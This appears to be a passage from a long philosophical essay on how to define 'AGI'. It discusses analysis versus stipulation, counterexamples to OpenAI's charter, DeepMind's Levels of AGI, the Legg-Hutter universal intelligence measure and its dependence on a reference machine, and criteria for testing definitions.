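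Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, ask what values lie behind such choices. They call intelligence a "thick" concept, meaning that the word describes and evaluates at once, as "health" does. They find value judgments in several places where definitions of AGI differ:

- **Economic value.** The charter puts paid work ahead of unpaid work. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar proposed a test in which a machine has several months to turn $100,000 into $1 million.
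- **Physical tasks.** Google DeepMind leaves them out. The Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's test requires a machine to enter an average American home and make coffee.
- **Individuals or groups.** Most definitions compare a machine with one person. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also considers the combined intellectual capacity of all humanity.
- **Goals.** Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as a means to any goal, so a machine that fills the world with paperclips could be extremely intelligent. On another view, intelligence includes working out which goals are worth pursuing, and this machine lacks it.

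Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept value judgments but want people to make them openly. They may be too quick to find such judgments. A researcher who measures only mental tasks need not think less of physical ones, just as an optician who tests only eyesight need not rank it above hearing. Their argument is stronger when a definition becomes a goal, because the definition then affects which machines people build. If people differ in what they value, a study of how they use the term will only record that difference.

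Even "general" is ambiguous. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) list eight notions of generality in machine learning. For example, "general" might mean that a system can already do many tasks, or that people could train it to do any task.

### Three counterexamples to the charter

Suppose the charter's definition were an analysis of what people mean by "AGI".

One counterexample is a company that builds a thousand programs and robots, each far better than people at one job and unable to do anything else. Together they outperform people at most economically valuable work, but nothing about them is general. The definition could exclude them by requiring one system to do all the work. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note that the charter, unlike many other definitions, does not explicitly emphasise generality.

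A second counterexample depends on prices. Suppose a machine outperforms people at work that earns $60 of every $100 in the economy. It is an AGI by the charter's definition, if we measure economic value by what work earns. The machine is cheap to run, so the price of this work falls by two thirds, and the same work now earns $20. The remaining work still earns $40. The machine now outperforms people at only a third of economically valuable work, so it no longer meets the definition, even though its abilities haven't changed. As *Definitional alignment* puts it, "economic value is not a cognitive property". Some forecasters address this by fixing the list of jobs at a particular date. They ask whether AI could automate more than 90 per cent of the economic roles that existed in 2025, whether or not anyone has done so.

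Third, a machine could be better than people at every kind of thinking but do nothing without step-by-step instructions. The charter excludes this machine because it requires an AGI to be highly autonomous. Many people would still call the machine an AGI. It also meets the definition in OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI*, which gives almost the same mission statement as the charter but defines AGI as "generally smarter than humans".

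OpenAI's charter introduces its definition of "AGI" with "by which we mean", so the definition is a stipulation and doesn't have to match how other people use the term. The counterexamples therefore don't refute it, though they would refute the claim that the charter captures what everyone means by "AGI". OpenAI could also use them to find what it needs to clarify if it wants to apply the definition, but it may not see this as urgent. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), Altman's new principles for the company are less about a future AGI and more about present concerns.

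### Why the search stalls

A counterexample works only if people agree about it. Suppose someone glances at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago and concludes, correctly, that it is ten past four. This person has a true belief and a good reason for it, but almost everyone denies that they *know* the time, so the case counts against defining knowledge as true belief with a good reason. People don't agree in this way about central cases of AGI, such as the machine that needs instructions or Astra. A case that one person uses as a counterexample to a definition is, to someone else, an ordinary example of AGI.

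The earliest uses of "AGI" don't settle what it means either. Gubrud wrote in 1997 that his advanced AGI systems did not have to be conscious. Pennachin and Goertzel, whose book made the term more widely known, described a program with "its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and dispositions". Toner lists that definition among many others, and her favourite is Joe Carlsmith's, which includes "the thing everyone else is talking about". Carlsmith's phrase is a joke, but some people probably do use the term that way, and if everyone did, there would be no definition to find by analysing usage.

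There may also be no condition that every AGI has to meet. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that no single feature is common to all games. Many involve winning and losing, for example, but a child throwing a ball at a wall does not win or lose. He thought games resemble each other the way members of a family do, with some sharing a nose and others a way of walking. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* similarly calls AGI "a family of related concepts".

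Family resemblance is weaker evidence against definitions than it may seem. Failing to find a common feature doesn't prove that there isn't one. The philosopher Bernard Suits later proposed that to play a game is to try voluntarily to overcome unnecessary obstacles, which covers many of Wittgenstein's examples. Even if there is no common feature, so that a definition can't list conditions that are each necessary, it can still require a minimum number of them. Suppose a system counts as an AGI if it succeeds at eight or more of Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks, and five systems each fail two tasks, with no two systems failing the same one. All five count as AGIs, although there is no task that all five can do.

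In "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), the philosopher W. V. Quine raised a deeper doubt about the highest grade of adequacy by asking what it is for two expressions to have the same meaning. Two expressions can apply to the same things and still differ in meaning. As far as anyone knows, every creature with a heart has kidneys, but "creature with a heart" does not mean "creature with kidneys". Quine argued that it doesn't help to require that the expressions necessarily apply to the same things, because the relevant sort of necessity is truth in virtue of meaning, which makes the explanation circular. He also thought that people's usage reflects both what they mean and what they believe about the world, and that nobody can cleanly separate the two.

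*Definitional alignment* reports that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Progress since then has made both dates look late, but the gap between them is still interesting because jobs consist of tasks, so the two milestones sound nearly the same. The researchers may have taken the two phrases to mean different things, or may have held inconsistent beliefs about a single event, and an analyst can't tell which from their answers alone.

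Paul Grice and Peter Strawson replied to Quine in 1956 that people do distinguish meaning from belief. If someone says that a three-year-old child understands advanced logic, we don't believe it, but if they say that the child is an adult, we don't understand what they mean. This reply works well for "adult" but less well for "AGI", because people who hear that Astra is an AGI often can't tell whether to doubt the speaker's facts or ask what the speaker means. Quine accepted definitions that explicitly introduce a new abbreviation, so his argument doesn't apply to stipulation. He also praised explication and took the set-theoretic definition of the ordered pair as a model for philosophy.

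Even a successful analysis would face the paradox of analysis, which is that an analysis seems to be either trivial or false. If "male sibling" means exactly what "brother" means, then "a brother is a male sibling" seems to tell us no more than "a brother is a brother". If it does tell us more, the two expressions apparently differ in meaning, and the analysis is wrong. The usual answer is that people can follow a rule without being able to state it. Children, for example, speak grammatically long before they can explain any grammar, so they learn something when they hear the rule. This answer works for words that people use by a common rule, but "AGI" seems to lack one.

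### What analysis is still good for

Even an unfinished analysis can show which uses of a term a new definition should keep. Almost everyone uses "AGI" to mean something that can handle many kinds of problem, and they don't apply it to chess computers or spam filters. A new definition should depart from this usage only for a very good reason. It can go either way on cases people disagree about, such as the machine that needs instructions.

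Analysis of ordinary usage also helps people notice when a definition has changed the subject, which Strawson feared explications would do. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite reports from December 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Two companies can use whatever trigger they like in a contract, but a program that only chose advertisements might earn that much, and people have not generally used "AGI" for such a program. If a newspaper reported that OpenAI had achieved AGI, its readers would draw conclusions that the contract does not support.

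### Defining "AI assistant"

"The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" (2024) describes a choice between analysing what an AI assistant is and deciding what the term should mean, given what people need it for. It calls the second approach conceptual engineering, a tradition that descends from Carnap's explication. The paper compares the everyday idea of chance, which one can analyse, with a probability measure, which mathematicians built because they needed something more exact.

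They chose engineering partly because the term was new and people applied it loosely to many technologies, so there might be no single concept to find. They also wanted to discuss a class of systems that raise similar ethical questions without arguing about whether each example was really an AI assistant.

They then had to decide whether to define an assistant by what it can do or by what it is *for*. Suppose an AI assistant is any system that performs tasks as its user expects. A system that sends an email its user never wanted would then not be an AI assistant, which is an odd way to describe an assistant that has made a mistake. If the definition refers to the system's intended function, it is an AI assistant that has malfunctioned. The researchers chose function, partly because people talk about human assistants this way. A sales assistant is someone who is supposed to help customers,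 even if they sometimes fail to. The researchers also left out moral conditions, such as a requirement that an assistant promote its user's well-being, because they expected people to disagree about how assistants ought to behave.

The researchers define an AI assistant as an artificial agent that people communicate with in ordinary language, and whose function is to plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user, in one or more fields, in line with what the user expects. To book a restaurant, for example, it might ask what food the user likes, check the user's calendar, search for a table, confirm the choice and fill in the booking form. A simple voice program that only sets timers falls outside the definition, although plenty of people would call it an AI assistant. That would be a counterexample to an analytic definition, but the researchers could accept it because the timer program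 raises few of the questions they wanted to discuss.

Only some of the reasons for stipulating a definition of "AI assistant" also apply to "AGI". The term is no longer new, and people already use it in forecasts, contracts and announcements, so redefining it may cause more confusion than redefining "AI assistant" did. But people use "AGI" at least as loosely, and after more than twenty years they still don't share a single concept that a definition could analyse.

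## Writing a stipulative definition

The researchers who defined "AI assistant" began with what they needed the term for. Anyone who stipulates a meaning for "AGI" should do the same, since people can only judge a stipulation by how well it serves its purpose. An economist who forecasts wages needs a definition that covers a system's cost and whether it can do physical work. A regulator needs a condition that someone can check before a company releases a system. A laboratory setting a goal for its researchers needs one they can't meet just by training a system for the test. One definition is unlikely to suit all three.

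The regulator may not need the word "AGI". *Position*, the paper that introduced Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", points out that the order in which a system acquires skills affects how dangerous it is. For example, a system that becomes very good at chemical engineering before it becomes good at ethical reasoning may be dangerous. A law that applied only to AGI would not cover that system if it was bad at most other things.

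### Choosing a form

The next choice is what kind of condition to set. The first three examples below come from *Position*.

| Form | Example | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | AI that can learn as wide a range of tasks as a person can | Covers tasks that nobody has thought of yet | Nobody can observe a capacity directly |
| Test | AI that succeeds at five set tasks, including cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines | People can usually agree on whether a system passed | A system may pass without being general |
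| Threshold on a scale | AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the median skilled adult | Shows how far a system still has to go | Someone has to choose the scale and the threshold |
| Economic effect | AI that has replaced most office workers | Concerns something that matters to many people | Depends on laws, prices and customers as well as on the system |

Defining a concept by a test can let in things that pass the test but don't fit the concept, even though a test seems to settle arguments. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, illustrate the problem with randomness. Roughly, an infinite sequence of digits is random if it has no significant regularity. Nobody can check for every possible regularity, so in practice people run many statistical tests. If passing those tests *defined* randomness, someone could construct a sequence with a regular pattern that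 passed them all, and it would count as random. Legg and Hutter conclude that one should define the concept as cleanly as possible and then look for better tests of it. They have the same worry about defining machine intelligence by IQ tests, since a program could consist of separate routines for number series, shapes and verbal analogies and be nearly useless at anything else.

The result of a test can also depend on who runs it. In the Turing test, judges hold typed conversations and try to tell people from machines. Legg and Hutter mention a judge who mistook a person for a machine because the person knew too much about Shakespeare.

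Researchers who want to discuss the future of AI are usually better off defining a term by a capacity and treating test results as evidence for that capacity. Two companies that sign a contract may still prefer to define the term by a test, because they have to know whether the contract's condition has been met.

### What "better than humans at most tasks" leaves open

Many definitions of AGI amount to "AI that is better than humans at most tasks". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* calls such definitions stipulations with hidden parameters, because whether a system counts as AGI depends on unstated choices.

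One of these is which humans to compare the system with. *Position* uses adults who have the relevant skill, so it would compare a system's written English only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. The choice matters most for rare skills. If 2 per cent of adults can program, a system that can write only trivial programs is better than 98 per cent of all adults, but it may be worse than every programmer. In 2026, Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* instead proposed a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult.

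Whoever writes the definition also has to decide which tasks to include. *Position* says that nobody can list everything a general intelligence could do, and suggests a benchmark to which testers keep adding tasks. A system could then pass the benchmark and later fail it without having changed. But if the list is fixed, developers can train their systems for it. The number of tasks also depends on how one divides them. Keeping a company's accounts could be one task or forty, so "most tasks" has no definite meaning until someone decides how to count.

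*Position* also does not specify what share of the tasks a system must master. It predicts that the share will be very high but below 100 per cent, since individual people's abilities are uneven too. Requiring a system to reach the human median at everything is much stricter than requiring it to match an ordinary person. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* divides cognition into ten faculties, such as attention, memory and social cognition. If people's scores in the ten were independent of each other, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. The real proportion would be higher, because people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others. With normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of faculties, it would be one in eleven.

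Cost and speed matter for some purposes. A system that costs $5,000 a day and does an accountant's work slightly better than an accountant might impress a cognitive scientist but would be no use to most employers. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* adds that a system that books a flight in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours.

The definition should also specify what tools the system may use. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends testing the whole system, including any built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together and because people will use the system with its tools. The people in the comparison group should then have the same tools. But if a test is meant to measure memory for historical events and the system can search the internet, the test only measures how well the system searches.

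The last parameter is autonomy. The OpenAI charter requires an AGI to be "highly autonomous". *Position* treats autonomy separately, with six levels from no AI, through AI as a tool or collaborator, to a fully autonomous agent. Under *Position*'s definition, the machine that thinks better than people but needs step-by-step instructions could be an AGI that people use as a tool.

The economist might fill in the parameters like this: an AGI is a single AI system that can do at least 90 per cent of the tasks on a published list of work tasks from 2025, at least as well as the median person who does them for a living. It must do them with internet access, without human help, and for no more than a person's wage. Other people may think that 90 per cent is too high or that plumbing shouldn't be on the list, but they can see which part of the definition they disagree with.

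### The six principles of "Levels of AGI"

After reviewing nine definitions, *Position* proposed six principles that any definition of AGI should follow. Each of them suits some purposes better than others.

1. **Define AGI by what a system can do, and ignore how it does it.** It is much easier to measure what a machine can do than to find out whether it thinks or is conscious. One objection is that a gigantic table of stored answers could pass any test of behaviour. Legg and Hutter accept this and say they would not care, as long as the machine really could solve a huge range of problems. But testers can only try a sample of problems, and knowing how a system works helps them predict what it will do with the rest.
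2. **Require both generality and performance.** Chess computers perform well but aren't general, and a language model that will attempt any mathematical problem but often gets the answer wrong is general without performing well. The drawback is that the definition then needs two thresholds. Agüera y Arcas, for whom generality is enough, would also object.
3. **Include cognitive and metacognitive tasks, but don't require physical ones.** Metacognitive tasks include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. Robotics was lagging behind other AI in 2023, and most definitions already left it out. *Position* concedes that a system may need a body to acquire some knowledge of the world. The exclusion is also a poor choice for the economist, because so much paid work is physical.
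4. **Ask what a system could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it.** A law that bans AI doctors doesn't make an AI system any worse at medicine. But performance in a laboratory can be misleading. *Position* rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as "expert" in principle but perhaps only "competent" in practice, because most users couldn't write good enough prompts. And for someone who wants to predict unemployment, deployment is the event that matters.
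5. **Test systems on realistic tasks that people value.** Tests that are easy to score may miss the skills people care about. Realistic tasks are often open-ended, however, so they may need human judges, who can disagree. People also disagree about which tasks are valuable.
6. **Define a series of levels instead of a single endpoint.** This makes room for several existing definitions. *Position* places Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's idea of AGI at the "emerging" level and the OpenAI charter's at "exceptional", where a system performs at least as well as 99 per cent of skilled adults. But a contract that takes effect "when AGI exists" still has to say which level it means.

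Google DeepMind has revised the framework a little since 2023. It renamed the fourth level from "virtuoso" to "exceptional" because it thought the new word described the level better. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* still ignores how a system works, but it adds the ten faculties and changes the comparison group. Its detailed list of abilities includes controlling a body or a robot, which fits awkwardly with the third principle. Google DeepMind calls the list a starting point and expects to revise it.

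### Two logical rules

A definition with a clear purpose and no missing parameters can still fail for logical reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two rules that the traditional theory of definitions imposes on stipulations.

The first rule, **eliminability**, is that every sentence containing the new term must have an equivalent sentence without it. Under the economist's definition, "no AGI exists" becomes "no single AI system can do at least 90 per cent of the tasks on the list", with the other conditions added. If a definition obeys this rule, people can always carry on the argument without the word, as Chalmers recommends.

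A circular definition can break the rule. Suppose someone defines an AGI as a system that can build an AGI:

$$x \text{ is an AGI} \iff x \text{ can build an AGI}.$$

Suppose we define an AGI as a system that can build an AGI. If we replace "AGI" on the right with its definition, we get "a system that can build a system that can build an AGI", which still contains the term, and repeating the substitution never removes it. The definition also fails to settle whether a computer virus that copies itself is an AGI. The virus is an AGI if its copies are, and its copies are AGIs if it is. We can consistently say either that the virus and its copies are AGIs or that nothing is.

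Some definitions that look circular are harmless. Mathematicians define powers by the rules $m^0=1$ and $m^{n+1}=m^n\cdot m$, and the second rule uses powers to define powers. This works because the exponent gets smaller at each step until it reaches zero, so $2^3$ becomes $2^2\cdot 2$, then $2^1\cdot 2\cdot 2$, then $2^0\cdot 2\cdot 2\cdot 2$, which is 8. The definition of AGI above has no such stopping point.

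The second rule is **conservativeness**. A definition must not make it possible to prove anything new in the old vocabulary. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, a stipulation shouldn't enable us to establish new things about the moon. More exactly, let $L$ be the language before the definition and $L^+$ the language with the new term and its definition added. For every sentence $A$ of $L$,

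$$\text{if } A \text{ is provable in } L^+, \text{ then } A \text{ is provable in } L.$$

Suppose a forecaster says, "Let 'AGI' be the name of the AI system that will be able to do every job by 2035." It follows that some AI system will be able to do every job by 2035. That claim doesn't contain the word "AGI", and nobody could prove it before the forecaster spoke. A stipulative definition shouldn't make such a claim provable. The forecaster could instead say that an AGI is any AI system that can do every job by 2035. This is harmless, because if no system can do every job by then, there are no AGIs in the forecaster's sense.

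People can break the rule less obviously by adding a consequence to a definition, as in "AGI is AI that can do whatever a person can, and can therefore improve itself without limit." If both halves are conditions, a system has to meet both to count as an AGI, and the definition doesn't show that meeting one leads to meeting the other. But if the first half is the definition and the second is supposed to follow from it, the speaker has assumed that any AI as capable as a person can improve itself without limit. That assumption needs an argument, and people who accept the definition may not notice that it is missing.

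A missing parameter can lead to a contradiction. Suppose we stipulate that $x$ is $G$ if and only if $x>y$ and $x<10$, without specifying $y$. The number 5 is $G$ if $y$ is 4 but not if $y$ is 6. If the definition holds for every $y$, then 5 both is and isn't $G$, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. "An AGI is an AI system that outperforms a person at most tasks" has the same defect unless it specifies the person. A system that outperforms Ann at most tasks, but not Bob, would both be and not be an AGI. In practice, people avoid the contradiction by assuming a particular sort of person, but they may not all assume the same sort.

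The two rules don't guarantee that a definition is any good. "An AGI is a computer that weighs more than a tonne" obeys both.

### From a rough idea of intelligence to a formula

Legg and Hutter tried to make a definition of intelligence fully precise. In a collection of existing definitions, they found a common core, which was an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In his MIRI post, Muehlhauser calls this "optimization power", the power to make the world fit one's preferences. He likes the idea because it applies to very different agents and because people usually care about performance, such as whether an AI system could replace human workers.

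Muehlhauser then revised his definition of intelligence to "optimization power divided by resources used". His reason was that if two agents are equally good at achieving their goals, the one that needs far fewer resources seems to be acting more intelligently. He admitted that this definition was still vague. Making it precise would require deciding which goals and environments count and how much each one matters. He suggested giving more weight to science than to abstract art, and more to our solar system than to the inside of a black hole.

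Legg and Hutter had already rejected including resources in the definition of intelligence. They point out that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. They would measure efficiency separately.

Even more strangely, Muehlhauser's ratio, taken literally, can rate an agent that achieves very little as more intelligent than one that achieves far more. If one agent scores 90 for optimization power and uses 30 units of energy, while another scores 10 and uses 2, their ratios are 3 and 5, so the second counts as more intelligent. A thermostat might do very well on this measure. Muehlhauser suggests in a footnote that a more precise version could include a penalty for using resources, and a small penalty would avoid this result. His reason for defining intelligence by performance also counts against the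 ratio. Someone who wonders whether AI will replace human workers needs to know both what it can do and what it costs, and neither can be read from a single ratio.

Legg and Hutter turn the common core into mathematics by describing an agent and an environment that take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment responds with an observation and a numerical reward. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. The best strategy with fair coins is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change the guess. The game is an environment, and Legg and Hutter think almost any problem can be put in this form.

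They define the intelligence of an agent $\pi$ as

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

Here $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in the environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so simpler environments count for more.

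The environments need unequal weights because there are infinitely many of them, and equal positive weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting because they think intelligent agents prefer simple explanations. In an IQ test, the correct next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. The formula $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ also gives those first four terms, but its fifth is 58. Anyone who answers 58 gets no marks, because the simpler rule is the more reasonable guess.

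The measure gives sensible results in some easy cases. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it does well in only one fairly complex environment. A simple program that usually repeats actions that have earned rewards scores higher because it does a little better than chance in a great many environments.

### Why the ranking depends on the reference machine

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language or, in the theory, on the "reference machine" that runs the programs. Legg and Veness (2011) illustrate this with Lisp and Prolog in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. Lisp is good at handling lists, so a reference machine like Lisp would give more weight to environments that lists can describe compactly. A machine like Prolog, which is built around logical rules, would give more weight to environments with a logical structure.

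For example, suppose there are only three environments, and the shortest programs for them are 1, 2 and 3 bits long on one reference machine, which gives weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. On another machine, the programs for the second and third environments are one bit longer, so the weights are 1/2, 1/8 and 1/16.

| | Reward in environment 1 | Reward in environment 2 | Reward in environment 3 | Intelligence on the first machine | Intelligence on the second machine |
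|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.525 | 0.488 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.588 | 0.419 |

Agent B is more intelligent on the first machine and agent A on the second, although neither the agents nor their rewards have changed. B is ahead only if the weights of environments 2 and 3 add up to more than four sevenths of the weight of environment 1.

Changing the machine provably alters the complexity of any environment by at most a fixed number of bits, because one can always add a program that translates between the two machines. A few hundred extra bits hardly matter when compressing a very long file. In Legg and Hutter's formula, though, complexity is in the exponent, so a difference of ten bits changes a weight by a factor of 1,024.

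Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the problem can be as bad as possible. For any rule of behaviour that a computer can follow, however stupid, they construct a reference machine that gives most of the weight to an environment where the agent can earn rewards as long as it obeys the rule, but gets nothing ever again once it breaks it. An agent that follows the rule then scores close to the maximum. AIXI, a theoretical agent, gets the highest possible score when it uses the same reference machine as the measure, but can score close to the minimum when the machines differ. Leike and Hutter conclude that intelligence in this sense is "entirely subjective". Hutter himself helped to invent the measure. Bennett cites the result as a reason to assess a program together with its hardware and surroundings.

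Legg and Hutter recognised in 2007 that rankings could change with the choice of reference machine. They expected the effect to be small for highly capable agents as long as people used simple machines. They hoped someone would find a natural way to pick the simplest, but admitted that nobody had found an elegant one. Legg and Veness suggest using either a very simple machine or one that resembles the real world, which would give the most weight to problems an agent is likely to meet there. A simple machine is much easier to build, but it favours small, abstract puzzles like those in IQ tests.

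These replies have some force. Leike and Hutter's machines are contrived, and nobody would choose one except to make a point. Someone who stipulates a definition can also name a reference machine, as they might specify a well-educated adult, and the ranking is then definite. But Legg and Hutter hoped for a measure free of human bias and subjective criteria. Leike and Hutter's result is a serious problem for that hope, because whoever chooses the machine still decides which tasks count.

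*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) makes a further objection. Almost all environments have a complexity of more than 100 bits, which is about the information a computer uses to store thirteen letters of ordinary text, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the simpler ones. Legg and Hutter could reply that they meant simple environments to count for more, but it is hard to believe that dealing with environments this simple makes up so much of intelligence.

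Even with a fixed reference machine, nobody can calculate the measure exactly. Finding the shortest program that produces something requires knowing what every shorter program does, but some of those run forever, and no general method can identify all the ones that do. Legg and Hutter accept this, as they do for randomness, because they were offering a definition and expected the tests to be approximate.

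Legg and Veness built such a test. They generated programs at random in a language with only a few symbols, used each program as an environment, and averaged the rewards an agent earned. They didn't need to add weights, because each extra bit halves the chance of generating a particular program. They threw out programs that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a turn, and about 90 per cent stayed within the limit.

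### An old word or a new one

Someone who has written a definition still has to choose a word for it. In 1938 the philosopher Charles Stevenson described "persuasive definitions", which change what a word describes but keep the feelings that go with it. "Cultured" used to be a compliment for people who were widely read and acquainted with the arts. If a speaker says that *true* culture is imaginative sensitivity, listeners who accept the definition will start to admire imaginative people and perhaps think less of well-read ones, without having heard an argument for doing so. People who talk about "true AGI" may be doing something similar. A company that stipulates a definition of AGI that is easy to meet also benefits from people's excitement about harder ones.

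A stipulative definition can mislead people even if nobody intends it to. In *The Easiest Way to Achieve Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng imagines a scientist who defines a robot as self-aware if it can recognise itself in a mirror. Such a robot isn't very hard to build. When newspapers report that it is self-aware, most readers won't have heard of the definition and will think the robot has whatever they already meant by self-awareness. Ng says something like this actually happened when many media outlets announced that a robot had passed the mirror test and was therefore self-aware.

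Ng worries that the same thing will happen with AGI, which he thinks most people understand as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. He jokes that the easiest way to achieve AGI might be to redefine it. He still thinks a careful new definition could give researchers a clear milestone if people widely accepted it. But the people who hear an announcement of AGI have to accept the definition too, and one in a technical paper won't reach most of them.

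The alternative is to coin a new term. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term suited his purpose of deciding how much attention a funder should give to advanced AI. It also avoids the question of whether a system is like a human mind, because a system could be transformative even if it was hopeless at many things that people find easy.

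"Transformative AI" is defined by its economic effect, which has the usual drawbacks. It is hard to tell whether a system is transformative until the transition is under way, and a very capable system might never become transformative if governments banned it. The threshold, "comparable to the industrial revolution", is also vague. But people who hear "transformative AI" for the first time are more likely to ask what it means than people who hear "AGI", because they don't assume they already know.

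A new term may not stay clear, and "AGI" was once new too. Readers also have to learn a new term, and they may not bother.

Naess's idea of precision gives a rough way to choose between keeping a word and coining a new one. If a definition only rules out some of what people already mean by "AGI", it is reasonable to keep the word and add a qualifier, as *Position* does with "competent AGI". If it includes things that hardly anyone would call AGI, such as a program that earns a great deal of money by choosing advertisements, a new word is better. However, qualifiers tend to disappear from headlines, so a company that announces a result to the public should describe what the system did. For example, readers will correctly understand "a robot recognised itself in a mirror", even though it is less exciting than "a robot is self-aware".

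## Testing a stipulative definition before relying on it

A stipulative definition can't be false, but it may classify things in ways its author never wanted, or people may apply it differently. It is better to find this out before putting the definition in a contract or a forecast. Carnap's account of explication suggests what to look for. He wanted a new concept to be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and simple. The definition of "planet" that the International Astronomical Union (IAU) adopted in 2006 illustrates all four requirements:

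- **Similarity.** The new concept should apply to much the same things as the old one. The IAU's definition kept eight of the nine recognised planets.
- **Exactness.** People should be able to apply the new concept by explicit rules. The IAU's rules are much clearer than what astronomers had before, although "cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit" doesn't specify how clear the neighbourhood must be. In practice this hardly matters. By the astronomer Steven Soter's estimate, each of the eight planets has thousands of times the mass of everything else in its orbital zone, while Pluto has less than a tenth of the mass of its neighbours.
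- **Fruitfulness.** The new concept should help people to state many general truths, such as scientific laws. Bodies that clear their orbits swept up most of the material near them as the solar system formed, so the IAU's definition groups together bodies with a similar history.
- **Simplicity.** The definition should be short and use manageable terms. Carnap ranked this below the other three. "A planet is Mercury, Venus, Earth, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus or Neptune" is simpler than the IAU's definition and more exact, but nobody could learn anything general from it.

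The requirements can conflict. Carnap's example was "fish", a word people once applied to whales because whales live in water. Zoologists excluded whales because they could make many more generalizations about the animals that remained. The new concept was less similar to the old one but more fruitful.

In 2019, the AI researcher Pei Wang applied Carnap's requirements to definitions of AI. He proposed defining intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources.

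### Whether an exact substitute changes the subject

Strawson objected that replacing a term with an exact substitute changes the subject, and his objection casts doubt on this whole procedure. For example, a benchmark score doesn't answer the question of whether a machine could ever really think.

He also raised a dilemma. To show that the new concept helps with the old problem, one has to explain how it relates to the old concept, which seems to require an exact grasp of the old concept. But anyone who already has that grasp has no need for a replacement.

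Carnap thought a rough grasp of a term was enough to start with. Before replacing the term, he would clarify it informally with examples, counterexamples and synonyms. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one might explain that "true" here means something like "accurate", and that "a true democracy" is a different use of the word. People can use both everyday language and exact concepts. In his reply to Strawson, Carnap compared everyday language to a pocketknife, which is useful for a hundred purposes, and an exact concept to a specialised cutting tool that does one job much better.

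Quine thought that an explication only has to serve the purposes that the troublesome old expression served, as the set-theoretic ordered pair does. It does not have to preserve a hidden meaning. Carnap relied on this standard when he answered Strawson.

On Quine's view, whether a definition of AGI changes the subject depends on what people wanted the term for. A definition in terms of tasks and costs addresses their question if they were worried about wages, but if they wanted to know whether a machine could have a mind, it changes the subject, and Strawson is right. Someone who stipulates a definition can list the purposes it should serve, then ask people who use the old term whether anything important is missing.

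### Similarity: trying the definition on test cases

A simple way to test for similarity is to collect some cases, write down how the definition should classify them, and then apply it. Writing the verdicts first makes it harder to adjust them later to suit the definition.

A definition of AGI should exclude a pocket calculator. This is worth checking even though it looks easy, because "a machine that outperforms nearly everyone at intellectual work" includes a calculator unless the definition specifies how much intellectual work the machine has to cover. The scoring system of Hendrycks and colleagues excludes the calculator, which could earn at most 2 per cent for arithmetic and 1 per cent for quick calculation, out of a possible 100.

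People disagree about systems with jagged abilities, so nobody can fault a definition just for including or excluding them, but it is still important to find out which it does. A commenter on *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* explains that these cases cause so much trouble because people, who had long known that a machine could be superhuman at chess alone, still assumed that anything able to do as many different things as GPT could also do the rest.

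The third case is a machine with the abilities of an ordinary adult. *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* points out that many definitions of AGI would exclude it. For example, "able to do anything a human can do on a computer" includes everything that Einstein could have done on a computer, and no single person is that good at everything, even though the phrase sounds like a description of ordinary human ability. Excluding such a machine is a serious failure of similarity, because human beings are the standard examples of general intelligence.

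One reply makes the opposite complaint, that a definition of AGI is bad if it *includes* most humans, because most people can't do the things that make humanity impressive. The reply adds that people have read for years that AGI might be extremely dangerous, and they weren't picturing a machine with the abilities of an average person. The original post answers that those warnings were mostly about superintelligence, which already has its own word.

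The two sides want to keep different parts of existing usage, one the connection with the word "general" and the other the predictions people made about AGI. No definition can keep both if the predictions were about something far more capable than a person. The post therefore uses several labels. "Baby AGI" can solve new kinds of problem at a level well within the human range, even if below average. "Weak AGI" reasons at a human level but may lack other abilities, such as long-term memory. "Strong AGI" can do everything an average person can do on a computer.

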